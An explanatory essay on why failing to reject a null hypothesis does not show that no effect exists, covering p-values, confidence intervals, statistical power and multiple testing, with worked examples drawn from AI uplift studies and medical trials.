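# Why failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that no relationship exists

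## What a significance test asks and what its result means

A significance test is a procedure for judging whether a pattern in data, such as a difference between two groups, is larger than chance variation would readily produce. If it is, researchers call the result statistically significant. If it is not, they call the result non-significant. A non-significant result does not justify concluding that the pattern does not exist, though many researchers and readers do conclude this, for example by inferring that a drug has no effect.

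Statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades, mostly with medicine and psychology in mind. It now matters in AI testing too, because developers and governments want to know how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do, including dangerous things. This help is usually called uplift, meaning the improvement in people's performance when they have access to an AI model, compared with existing resources such as the internet. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who have only those resources. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 researchers who run such experiments, reports that the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating models. Seven of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews examined whether a model could help an attacker.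 When a study of that kind finds "no significant uplift", it is easy to take the result as showing that the model is safe.

Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, prefers "treatment effect", which may be positive, negative or zero. But "uplift" remains in common use, and a measured uplift can be negative.

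Nearly all the studies in those interviews were randomized controlled trials. The researchers randomly assign each participant either to a treatment group, which here gets the AI model, or to a control group, which does the same task without it. In safety testing the control group usually keeps basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Without random assignment, the keener or more skilled people might end up with the model, and their skill would look like the model's help. Testing the same people before and after they get the model is a poor substitute, since people also improve with practice. Random assignment does not make the two groups identical. One will contain a few more able people by chance, so the average scores will differ somewhat even if the model is useless, and significance tests exist to deal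 with these chance differences.

### A worked example

In an invented study, 50 people attempt a difficult technical task, 25 with an AI model and 25 without, and each receives a score. The scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, so roughly two thirds of people fall within 2 points of their group's average. The group with the model averages 0.7 points more than the group without. The sample is on the small side but not unusually so. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

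The researchers want to know the true difference, the one they would see if they could run the experiment on an unlimited number of similar people. The null hypothesis, which they try to reject, is that this difference is exactly zero. The alternative hypothesis, which they would adopt in its place, is that the model raises scores. This makes the test one-sided; a two-sided test would also count a harmful effect as a departure from the null hypothesis. Before seeing any scores, they also set the significance level, the cut-off for rejection, at the customary 5%.

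They now need to know how much the difference between two such averages would bounce around from luck alone. The measure of this is the standard error. The variance of one group's average is the variance of individual scores (2² = 4) divided by the number of people, and for two separate groups the variances add:

standard error = √(4/25 + 4/25) = √0.32 ≈ 0.57 points

The observed difference of 0.7 is therefore 0.7/0.57, or about 1.24, standard errors above zero. Averages of this many scores vary in a pattern close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, and in that distribution about 11% of the area lies more than 1.24 standard errors above the centre. That figure, 0.11, is the one-sided p-value. (The two-sided p-value is twice as large, about 0.22, because it also counts differences of 0.7 or more in the other direction.)

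The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. If the model were useless and the team ran the same study a thousand times, the group with the model would lead by 0.7 points or more in about 110 of those runs. That is about 11%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the team does not reject the null hypothesis. A lead of about 0.93 points or more would have been significant.

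Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value concerns all the assumptions behind its calculation, of which the null hypothesis is only one. In an uplift study, another is that the control group did not use AI. If several of its members consulted a commercial chatbot at home, a hazard listed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the gap between the groups would shrink and the p-value would tend to rise, however helpful the model was. A further assumption is that nobody scored the task in several ways and then reported the most convenient result.

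### Two kinds of error

The 5% cut-off has no deep justification. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, noted that a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its centre, in either direction, one time in 20, and called it "convenient to take this point as a limit". He regarded the p-value as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis in a particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson soon turned testing into a rule for making decisions that would control the rate of mistakes over many uses. Present-day practice combines the two approaches. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, think this combination is one reason people misread the results. This seems plausible, because the significance level, a property of the procedure that researchers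 choose in advance, is easy to confuse with the p-value, which is calculated from one set of data, when two such similar numbers appear in the same sentence.

The Neyman-Pearson rule can lead to two kinds of mistake. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, as when the model is useless but the team announces uplift. At a significance level of 5%, this happens in about 5% of studies of useless models, provided the test's assumptions hold. A false negative is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, as when the model helps but the team gets a non-significant result. The significance level does not cap the rate of false negatives, which depends on the size of the study and of the real effect (the probability of avoiding one is the test's power). On the same page where he proposed his limit, Fisher warned that small effects would escape notice if there were too few data.

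### The range of answers that fit the data

So far the team has tested only one value for the true difference, zero, but it can test others the same way. If the true difference were 1.4 points, the observed 0.7 would be 1.24 standard errors below the true value instead of 1.24 above it, and the two-sided p-value would again be 0.22. A true difference of 2 points gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the test rejects it. The values that a two-sided test at the 5% level does not reject are those within 1.96 standard errors of 0.7, or from about -0.4 to 1.8 points. This range is the 95% confidence interval.

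The "95%" describes the method. If many teams ran sound studies and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Any single interval either contains it or does not, and saying there is "a 95% chance that the truth lies between -0.4 and 1.8" requires further assumptions about which effects were plausible before the study. Many people get this wrong. In a Dutch survey that Lytsy and colleagues describe, only about 2% of the students and researchers who answered recognised that all six listed statements about a confidence interval were false. For most purposes, it is enough to treat the interval as the set of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data.

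### Two sentences that sound alike

The invented team could report its result as "we did not find a difference" or "we found that there is no difference". These are "quite different statements", as Altman and Bland (1995) wrote in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, though people treat them as the same in conversation. Altman and Bland objected to calling non-significant trials "negative" because the label implies the second statement when the result supports only the first.

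In the example, only the first sentence is true, and even that needs a charitable reading, because the team did see a difference of 0.7 points, though it wasn't large enough to reject the null hypothesis. The second sentence is a claim about the model, and the study gives it little support. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 1.8 points, which is nine tenths of a standard deviation. An uplift of that size would put the average person with the model ahead of about four in five people without it. Someone who read "no difference" in a summary probably wouldn't guess that the study had left this possibility open.

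Investigators have made this mistake in real trials. Altman and Bland describe one that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for patients bleeding from swollen veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients and found no significant difference, and the investigators concluded that the two treatments were equally effective. But the trial's 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

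Psychology articles often misread a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, each of which mentioned a non-significant result. They accepted wording such as "we did not find an effect" but counted statements that there was no effect as misreadings. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles made this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect was real and the study had missed it. The first estimate is probably somewhat high, because the coders also counted softer phrases, such as calling two groups "similar", and when an article contained both a careful sentence and a careless one, they very often chose the careless one as more revealing. Still, between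 54% and 62% of articles stated outright that the effect was absent in the population at large.

Writers may mean "no difference" as shorthand, but readers may not interpret it that way. Presenting results as confidence intervals seems to make this misreading much less common, though it doesn't eliminate it. In research on Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues summarise, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval.

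### What a p-value is not

A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In the example, a p-value of 0.11 does not mean there is an 11% chance that the model does nothing and an 89% chance that it does something. The p-value is how often such data would turn up if the model did nothing, so it can't also measure how likely it is that the model does nothing. The same fifty scores also gave a one-sided p-value of 0.11 and a two-sided one of 0.22, and these can't both be the probability that the true difference is exactly zero, which both calculations assumed.

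The same numbers could come from an experiment on a different treatment, in which all fifty people worked without AI, 25 with instructions on blue paper and 25 on white, and the blue group scored 0.7 points higher. The p-value would again be 0.11, but few people would think blue paper as likely to raise scores as an AI model. They would be relying on what they knew before the experiment, which the p-value does not take into account. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written by Wasserstein and Lazar and issued by the American Statistical Association in 2016, describes a p-value as a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, and not about the explanation itself.

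People with years of statistical training misinterpret the results of significance tests. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret these results. The questions varied too much to yield a single error rate, but one of the most common mistakes throughout was believing that a p-value gives the probability of a hypothesis. In a widely copied 1986 survey, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a significant result and six statements about it, all of them false. Between 60% and 86% of the psychologists agreed with each of three of the statements. When other researchers later showed the same six statements to people who taught research methods, 80% accepted at least one. Researchers who test this knowledge also make mistakes. One survey offered three definitions of the p-value, all of them wrong, and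 counted the definition of the significance level as correct.

A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of 3 units between treatment and control, one with a standard error of 2 and the other with a standard error of 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. The two estimates differ only in precision, but a reader who sorted them by significance would wrongly conclude that the trials conflict.

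A large p-value is also weaker support for the null hypothesis than it looks. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that many other hypotheses may fit the same data as well or better. In the invented study, a true uplift of 1.4 points fits the fifty scores exactly as well as no uplift does, and every value between the two fits them better.

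## Why the same test can reject a null hypothesis but not prove it

The invented study was small and its result inconclusive, and a larger study would narrow the range of effects that fit the data. But even a very large study could not show that the effect is exactly zero, although it could easily give strong evidence that the effect is not zero. This difference comes from the form of the two inferences, not from the sample size.

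### Two patterns of argument

Suppose a dead battery would stop a car from starting, and the car starts. Then the battery is not dead. This form of inference, called modus tollens, is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Now suppose the car does not start, and the driver concludes that the battery is dead. That does not follow, because the tank might be empty instead. This fallacy is called affirming the consequent. The psychologist Paul Meehl (2003) compared the two patterns in a presentation on appraising theories, because researchers confuse them when they interpret experiments.

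Rejecting a null hypothesis resembles modus tollens. If the invented study had produced a significant result, the team could have argued:

- If the model does nothing, a lead of 0.93 points or more is improbable.
- The group with the model led by 0.93 points or more.
- Therefore the model does something.

In fact the lead was 0.7 points. Someone who concludes from this that there is no uplift is arguing:

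- If the model does nothing, a lead of less than 0.93 points is probable.
- The lead was less than 0.93 points.
- Therefore the model does nothing.

Neither argument is valid as it stands. Changing "improbable" to "impossible" would make the argument for rejection valid, but the argument for no uplift would remain invalid even if "probable" were changed to "certain", because other hypotheses might also make the same result certain.

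In this study, other hypotheses make a non-significant result nearly as probable as the null hypothesis does. A model with no true uplift would produce such a result 95% of the time, a model with a true uplift of 0.1 points about 93% of the time, and a model with a true uplift of 0.3 points about 87% of the time. If the result were enough to show that the uplift is zero, the same reasoning would show that it is 0.1, and it cannot be both.

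Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a naturalist at a British government fisheries laboratory, complained in a 1935 letter to *Nature* that many British researchers used one test to show both that a hypothesis was untrue and that its reverse was true. If a sample did not differ significantly from a normal distribution, they assumed that it came from one, though an infinite number of other distributions would have fitted at least as well. *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints the letter and the replies.

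One of the replies contains a good example of the fallacy. The astronomer James Jeans had argued that if the universe were very old, the orbits of double stars would have a particular spread of shapes. He found that spread in his data, called the agreement "far too good to be accidental", and took it as strong evidence of great age. The statistician Karl Pearson then calculated p-values for the fit. The p-value was 0.79, a very good fit, for the 83 stars with the least elongated orbits, but below one in a million for all 116 stars. Jeans had left out the others because very elongated orbits are hard to detect, and he may have been right to do so. But the p-value of 0.79 did not show whether his theory was true or merely matched the part of the data he had kept.

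### Why no finite sample singles out zero

A confidence interval narrows as the number of people in the study grows. With 25 people in each group, the 95% interval in the example extends about 1.1 points either side of the observed difference. With 2,500 in each group it would extend about 0.11 points, and with 250,000 about 0.011. The interval shrinks tenfold each time the sample grows a hundredfold, but it never shrinks to a single value, so an interval that contains zero also contains infinitely many other values.

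Even if the two groups of 250,000 had exactly the same average score, that would not prove that the true difference is zero. Zero would fit the data best, but a tie would be about 98% as probable if the true difference were a thousandth of a point as it would be if the true difference were zero. However many people the team recruits, some non-zero effect will be small enough to fit the data almost as well as zero does.

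By contrast, the team can reject zero with any interval that lies entirely to one side of it. If the model has any real effect, however small, a large enough study will very probably produce such an interval. The team would need infinitely many participants to confirm zero this way.

### Fisher's tea-tasting experiment

The best-known statement that a null hypothesis is never proved comes from Ronald Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935), in a chapter later reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). In its example, a woman says she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and she has to sort them by which was poured first. The null hypothesis is that the order of pouring does not affect her judgments.

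There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who was guessing would sort them all correctly one time in 70, or 1.4%. Fisher was willing to count that as significant. If she mixes up one cup of each kind, however, the result is not significant, because someone guessing would do at least that well 17 times in 70, or about 24%. With twelve cups, six of each kind, the result would still be significant after the same mistake, because someone guessing would do at least that well only 37 times in 924, or 4%.

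A woman who can usually, but not always, tell whether the milk or the tea was poured first might fail Fisher's test with eight cups and pass it with twelve. Her failure with eight would not have shown that she lacked the ability. Fisher concluded that a larger experiment is more sensitive, because it can detect a smaller departure from the null hypothesis, but that an experiment of any size is "capable of disproving, but never of proving" that hypothesis.

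Fisher said that experimenters usually ignore non-significant results. In his reply to Buchanan-Wollaston, he agreed that it is a logical fallacy to treat a hypothesis as proved because the facts do not contradict it. He added that only people who misunderstood significance tests could make an "error of the second kind", the older name for a false negative, since nobody else would accept a null hypothesis. Inman finds Fisher less consistent than this sounds. Fisher also held that researchers have demonstrated a phenomenon only when they can design an experiment that rarely fails to give a significant result, and it is hard to see how they could judge that without considering false negatives.

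The statistician Harold Jeffreys criticized Fisher's position, comparing Fisher's null hypothesis to a coconut at a fairground, set up only "to stand until it is hit". Wagenmakers and van Doorn quote the remark with approval in *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You*, because scientific laws often take the form of null hypotheses, and on Fisher's account no experiment could provide a measure of evidence for them.

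### "Accepting" as a way of acting

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson spoke of accepting a hypothesis, which is probably one reason why people think a test can confirm one. But in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they said that no test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They proposed instead rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. For example, one could calculate a quantity from the data, reject the hypothesis if the quantity exceeds a limit, and accept it otherwise. They wrote that such a rule "tells us nothing" about whether the hypothesis is true in a given case. They also described the options when the data fall short of the limit as "accepting it or remaining in doubt".

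An AI developer could adopt a rule of this kind, such as treating a model as harmless unless a test rejects the null hypothesis of no uplift. "Accepting" the hypothesis would then describe what the developer does with the model, leaving open what anyone should believe about it. Whether the rule is good depends on how often it would let a harmful model through and how bad that would be. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to an old question about how many votes a panel of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Mathematics can show how to control the risks of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

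Two decades later, in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher objected to treating significance tests as "acceptance procedures", and blamed the idea on mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences. Neyman answered in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) that a purely probabilistic theory of tests must also consider the alternatives to the hypothesis being tested. They never settled the quarrel, but neither thought that a non-significant result alone justifies believing that an effect is absent.

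### How far the comparison with Popper goes

The asymmetry reminds many people of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that observations can refute a scientific theory but never verify it, because theories make universal statements. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes that claim by modus tollens.

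Unlike "all swans are white", which rules out black swans, the null hypothesis that the model has no effect on average scores does not rule out any result. A lead of 5 points would be very unlikely if the model were useless, but not impossible. Popper conceded in the same book that experience cannot strictly falsify a statement about probabilities. Scientists therefore have to agree on how improbable a result must be before they treat a hypothesis as refuted. The 5% level is a fairly lenient example of such an agreement.

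Popper also admitted that people can always avoid a refutation by adding an assumption. After a significant result, for example, defenders of a null hypothesis can suggest that the graders knew who had used the model. Popper's answer was to make avoiding such escapes a rule of scientific method. If the suspicion is reasonable, researchers can address it by repeating the study more carefully.

The comparison with Popper is weakest on which hypothesis is at risk. Popper wanted scientists to expose their own theories to refutation. In much of psychology, the researcher's theory predicts only that there will be some difference, and the researcher tries to refute the hypothesis of no difference, which no one involved believes. Meehl showed in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that more precise experiments therefore make a theory harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm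 in psychology. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so a more precise measurement gives it more chances to fail. But if two groups always differ at least slightly, a sufficiently precise psychological study will almost always find a significant difference in one direction or the other. A worthless theory that predicts only the direction would then be "confirmed" about half the time.

### Rejection is not disproof either

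A significant result does not strictly disprove a null hypothesis, because improbable things happen. Jacob Cohen's *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994) illustrates this with an example from Pollard and Richardson. Very few Americans sit in Congress, so someone who meets a senator could reason that the senator is probably not American. The premises are true and the conclusion is absurd, but researchers use the same form of argument when they reject a null hypothesis and call it improbable. Falk and Greenbaum, in *Significance Tests Die Hard*, call this the illusion of probabilistic proof by contradiction, and think it persists partly because it resembles modus tollens.

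Cohen also gives a numerical example. About 2% of adults have schizophrenia, and a screening test detects 95% of those who have it and gives a negative result for 97% of those who do not. The null hypothesis is that a person does not have schizophrenia. If that is true, the probability of a positive result is only 3%, so a clinician who sees one rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. But among 1,000 people, about 50 will test positive, and roughly 30 of those will not have the condition, so the rejected hypothesis still has a probability of about 60% for someone who tests positive.

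This is a good objection to treating rejection as proof, or to reading the 5% as the share of rejections that are mistaken. But it does not show that inferring an effect from a rejection is as weak as inferring no effect from a failure to reject. The reasoning in the Congress example fails because membership is improbable for an American but impossible for a foreigner, since members must be citizens. A result that is improbable under one hypothesis counts against it only if some rival hypothesis makes the result more probable, which is close to what Neyman told Fisher. A trial of an AI model usually has such a rival, because a lead that is very improbable if the model is useless is much more probable if the model helps.

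The two conclusions also have different error rates. With a 5% significance level, a team will announce an effect in at most 5% of studies of a model with no effect. But if the model has a very slight effect, a team that announces "exactly zero" after every non-significant result will be wrong in nearly 95% of studies.

Replication can greatly strengthen the case against a null hypothesis, but it cannot prove one. Fisher thought that no single experiment, however significant, was enough to establish a phenomenon, and Cohen likewise concludes that psychologists must finally rely on replication. If a model were useless, three independent studies would all give significant results at the 0.05 level only about once in 8,000 attempts. Three non-significant studies together narrow the interval around zero somewhat, but it still contains infinitely many other values.

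### Null hypotheses that nobody should believe

Other critics think the question of proving a null hypothesis is pointless because the hypothesis is nearly always false. Meehl wrote in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that it is "quasi-always false" in the softer areas of psychology. Cohen called a null hypothesis of exactly zero the "nil hypothesis" and said it could be true only inside a computer simulation. He quotes the statistician John Tukey's milder claim that the effects of A and B are always different, "for some decimal place". Karl Pearson made a similar point in 1935, saying he had never seen a normal curve fit anything once there were enough observations.

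Cohen describes an unpublished study in which Meehl and David Lykken took 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high school students, including birth order, religious preference, number of siblings and leisure activities, and tested every pair for an association. All 105 tests were significant, and 96% had p-values below one in a million. Many of the associations were too large to dismiss as an effect of the sample size. Meehl called this background of real but uninteresting associations the "crud factor".

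But the Minnesota students were not in an experiment. Family income, religion and town all influence one another, so it would be odd if birth order and hobbies were completely unconnected. Random assignment removes such connections, apart from chance differences. So Cohen made a partial exception for randomized experiments, and for cases such as clairvoyance where any departure from chance would be interesting. An effect of exactly zero is quite believable when the treatment is blue paper or a supposed psychic power. It is harder to believe when the treatment is an AI model. The model will probably save some people a little time and mislead others, and there is no reason these effects should cancel exactly.

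A test can also be useful when everyone knows its null hypothesis is false, because it may reveal the direction of the effect. According to Tukey, researchers can be fairly sure which of A and B is larger if the difference is significant, but the direction remains uncertain if it isn't. Knowing the direction is useful in an uplift study, though most readers want to know more than that.

This criticism does not justify inferring "no effect" from a non-significant result. If the effect was almost certainly not zero before the study, a non-significant result cannot show that it was zero. The more useful question is how large the effect is. Serlin and Lapsley proposed a "good-enough principle" in response to Meehl in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, and Cohen endorsed their idea of testing a range of small effects instead of a single point.

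### The role of the null hypothesis

In his second reply in *Nature*, which Inman also reprints, Karl Pearson objected to the idea that positive claims can be established and negative ones cannot. He pointed out that if a hypothesis is false, its reverse must be true, so a test that could show hypotheses to be false but never show any to be true would be a contradiction.

He was right about the logic, and the invented study shows what follows from it. Suppose the team had taken as its null hypothesis that the model raises scores by 2 points or more. The observed lead of 0.7 points is 2.3 standard errors below 2, and if the true uplift were 2 points, a lead that small or smaller would occur only about 1% of the time. The team can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level, and its conclusion is a negative claim: the model does not raise scores by as much as 2 points. It comes from the same fifty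 scores that could not show an effect of zero. (Researchers who want to show that an effect is too small to matter do something similar, with a margin they fix in advance.)

Positive claims can be just as hard to establish. Fisher noted that a single mistake would disprove the claim that the tea-taster is never wrong, but no finite number of correct cups could prove it. The claim that she has no ability is in the same position. Both claims are exact, which Fisher required of a null hypothesis because the experimenter has to calculate from it how often each result would occur. "She has some ability" is too vague for that because it doesn't specify how often she would be right.

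Wagenmakers and van Doorn read this passage as saying that a significant result can justify rejecting the null hypothesis but never accepting that she has some ability. That seems too strong, because a few pages earlier Fisher says that if she sorted every cup correctly, "we should admit that the lady had made good her claim". He refused to use the vague hypothesis as the starting point of a test, but this does not rule out believing it after the test.

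The asymmetry is between exact claims and claims that cover a range. Data with random error can rule out an exact value, but they can't prove one because they can't rule out every value close to it. They can rule out a range of values, or place the effect within one, whether people would call the result positive or negative. Logic does not prevent us from proving a negative. Neyman and Pearson remarked in a footnote that finding a black ball in a sample shows with certainty that there is one in the bag. Emptying the bag and finding none would also settle the question.

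### Correcting the slogan

Textbooks and teachers often shorten this to "you cannot prove a null hypothesis". The slogan is a sound warning against reading a non-significant result as "no effect". But significant results don't amount to proof either, and people who hear the slogan may conclude that evidence can never favour a null hypothesis. Cohen's screening example shows that it can. Of the 950 or so people in 1,000 who test negative, only about one has schizophrenia, so a result that fails to reject the null hypothesis makes that hypothesis almost certain. This works because the alternative is definite, the test seldom misses the condition, and the condition is known to be rare. An alternative that includes every possible size of uplift, however small, is not definite in this way.

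The slogan also leads people to think, wrongly, that nobody can show an effect to be small. A more accurate version is that a non-significant result does not by itself establish that an effect is exactly zero. No finite sample with random error can distinguish zero from every effect close to it, but data can make zero more or less credible and can rule out effects above a stated size.

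## How a study can miss a real effect

A non-significant result cannot show that an effect is zero. How large an effect a study could have missed depends largely on its power, the probability that its test rejects the null hypothesis when there is a real effect of a stated size. Researchers can calculate power before they recruit anyone. If the team in the invented example had done so, it would have learned that its study had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a fairly large uplift.

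### Calculating power

With 25 people in each group, the team needed a lead of about 0.93 points for a significant result. If the model truly raises scores by 1 point, or half a standard deviation, the average person with the model would do better than about 69% of the people without it.

If the team ran this study many times, the leads would be normally distributed around 1 point, with a standard error of 0.57 points. The cut-off of 0.93 is about 0.12 standard errors below 1, so about 55% of the leads would exceed it, which makes the study's power about 55%. In the other 45% of runs, the team would find no significant uplift, even though the model helps people a good deal.

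The same steps work for any comparison of two averages. Let δ be the true effect, σ the standard deviation of individual scores and n the number of people in each group. The standard error is then σ√(2/n), and a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects zero when the lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Therefore:

power = Φ(δ / (σ√(2/n)) − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With δ = 1, σ = 2 and n = 25, the expression in brackets is 1.77 − 1.645, or about 0.12, and Φ(0.12) is 0.55. (A real team would also have to estimate σ from its own scores, which lowers the power very slightly.)

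To plan a better study, the team can run the calculation backwards. For 90% power, the cut-off must lie 1.28 standard errors below the true effect, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The cut-off is itself 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the true effect has to be 1.645 + 1.28 ≈ 2.93 standard errors from zero. This gives:

n = 2 × 2.93² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 17.1 × (2/1)² ≈ 69 people per group

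That is nearly three times as many people as the team had. Small effects take many more people to detect, because δ is squared in this formula. If the true uplift were half a point, the team would need about 275 people per group. The team could also try to reduce the noise in the scores. A scoring method that halved the standard deviation to 1 point would raise the power of the original 50-person study from 55% to 97%.

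A study with high power can still miss an effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a pain study with 90% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Such a study would miss a true difference of that size one time in ten, and smaller ones more often.

A study designed for 90% power has that power only if the true effect is at least as large as its planners assumed, and planners tend to be optimistic. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, note that medical investigators usually choose a target effect that seems feasible or that they can afford to detect, and seldom the smallest effect that would matter to patients. The effects trials observe are, on average, much smaller than these targets. A team that recruited 69 people per group in the hope of a 1-point uplift would have only 43% power if the true uplift were half a point.

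### The price of testing many outcomes

Researchers often measure more than one outcome. Suppose the team scores its participants on 50 separate tasks and tests each for uplift at the 5% level. If the model provides no uplift on any task and the tasks are independent, the team will get 2.5 false positives on average and has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

The usual remedy, partly because it is so simple, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each test would need a significance level of 5%/50, or 0.1%. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the separate chances, 50 × 0.1% = 5%, whether or not the tasks are independent.

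But a stricter significance level makes real effects harder to detect. The lead must exceed 3.09 standard errors instead of 1.645, which raises the cut-off from 0.93 points to about 1.75. If the model truly adds 1 point on some task, the test for that task has about 9% power.

| True uplift (points) | 25 per group, one test | 69 per group, one test | 25 per group, 50 tests with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
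| 0.5 | 22% | 43% | 1% |
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 84% | over 99% | 33% |
| 2 | 97% | over 99% | 67% |

To get back to 90% power for a 1-point uplift, the team would need about 153 people per group. With only 25, they would expect a significant result on just four or five of the 50 tasks, even if the model added a point on all of them. The team could then accurately report "no significant uplift on 45 of 50 tasks", and most readers would wrongly conclude that the model didn't help on those 45.

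Hemming and colleagues point out that researchers can correct confidence intervals in the same way, widening them as the number of tests grows. For a task with a lead of 0.7 points, the interval of −0.4 to 1.8 becomes roughly −1.2 to 2.6. Readers can at least see from the wider interval how little the study has settled about that task.

The correction makes sense when the main worry is announcing an effect that doesn't exist, as when a company wants to sell a drug. It is harder to justify when missing a real effect would be just as bad, as in an early OpenAI study of AI help with planning biological attacks, which used the correction. Medical trials usually avoid much of the problem by naming one primary outcome in advance, which the investigators can test at the full 5% level.

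### Trials that were too small

The octreotide trial of treatments for bleeding veins had low power. Altman and Bland report that the investigators calculated they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. A test at the 5% level also has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so the trial was about as likely to produce a significant result if the treatments were identical as if they differed by that amount.

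Sung, Yung and colleagues (1993), in *Octreotide infusion or emergency sclerotherapy for variceal haemorrhage*, found that sclerotherapy, the older injection treatment, initially controlled the bleeding in 90% of patients and octreotide in 84% (p = 0.55). Their abstract gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference as 0 to 19.5 percentage points, but a lower limit of zero does not fit a p-value that large. With about 50 patients in each group, the interval should run from roughly −7 to 19, so octreotide might have been several points better than sclerotherapy or nearly 20 points worse.

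Trials this weak were normal at the time. Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978), in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, re-examined 71 "negative" trials and calculated how likely each had been to detect an improvement of 25% or 50%. In 67 of the 71, the risk of missing a true 25% improvement was above 10%. In 50 of them the same was true of a 50% improvement, which very few treatments achieve. (Altman and Bland say that these trials came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–9, but that is where the survey itself appeared. The trials were older and came from 20 journals.)

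The survey was famous but seems to have changed little. In *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994) examined all 383 randomized trials published in three leading medical journals in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. They classified 102 as negative and could calculate power for 70 of those. Only 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference between the treatments, and only 36% had it for a 50% difference. Neither figure rose consistently over the 15 years. None of the negative trials from 1975 reported how the sample size was chosen, compared with 43% of those from 1990. Only 20 of the 102 reports discussed whether the observed difference would matter to patients.

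Missing a real effect can harm patients. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of the trials had given a significant result, so someone comparing the number of significant and non-significant results would have concluded that the drugs probably did not work. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the treatment reduced deaths by 22%, a highly significant result. If each trial had 20% power, an effective drug would produce about five significant results in 24 trials. Altman and Bland blame the run of non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the drug's value.

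### Reading the interval

Most readers of a finished study don't know its power, but they don't need to if they have a confidence interval. They can see which effects the interval includes and consider whether any of them would matter, which is more informative than only checking whether it includes zero.

The 50-person study is an example of a wide interval, −0.4 to 1.8 points, and an inconclusive result.

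Now suppose a team runs a much larger study, testing a model on 2,500 people per group, and finds a lead of 0.02 points. The confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. This result is also non-significant, but it is far more informative because the interval contains only effects smaller than about a fifteenth of a standard deviation. For most purposes, the team could say that the model makes hardly any difference to average scores on this task.

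A third team, also with 2,500 people per group, finds a lead of 0.15 points, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.26. This is significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.004, and a press release might announce that AI improves performance. But the uplift is at most about an eighth of a standard deviation, and possibly much less. The two large studies agree closely about how much AI helps, although only one of them is significant. The two non-significant studies have much less in common. (How small an effect must be before it stops mattering is a judgement about the task.)

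Hemming and colleagues discuss a similar case from a real trial, ORBITA, in which 230 patients with chest pain had either a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries or a placebo procedure. The treated patients gained 16.6 seconds more exercise time than the others, with a confidence interval of −8.9 to 42.0 seconds. The abstract concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo. But the interval easily includes 30 seconds, the gain the investigators had designed the trial to look for.

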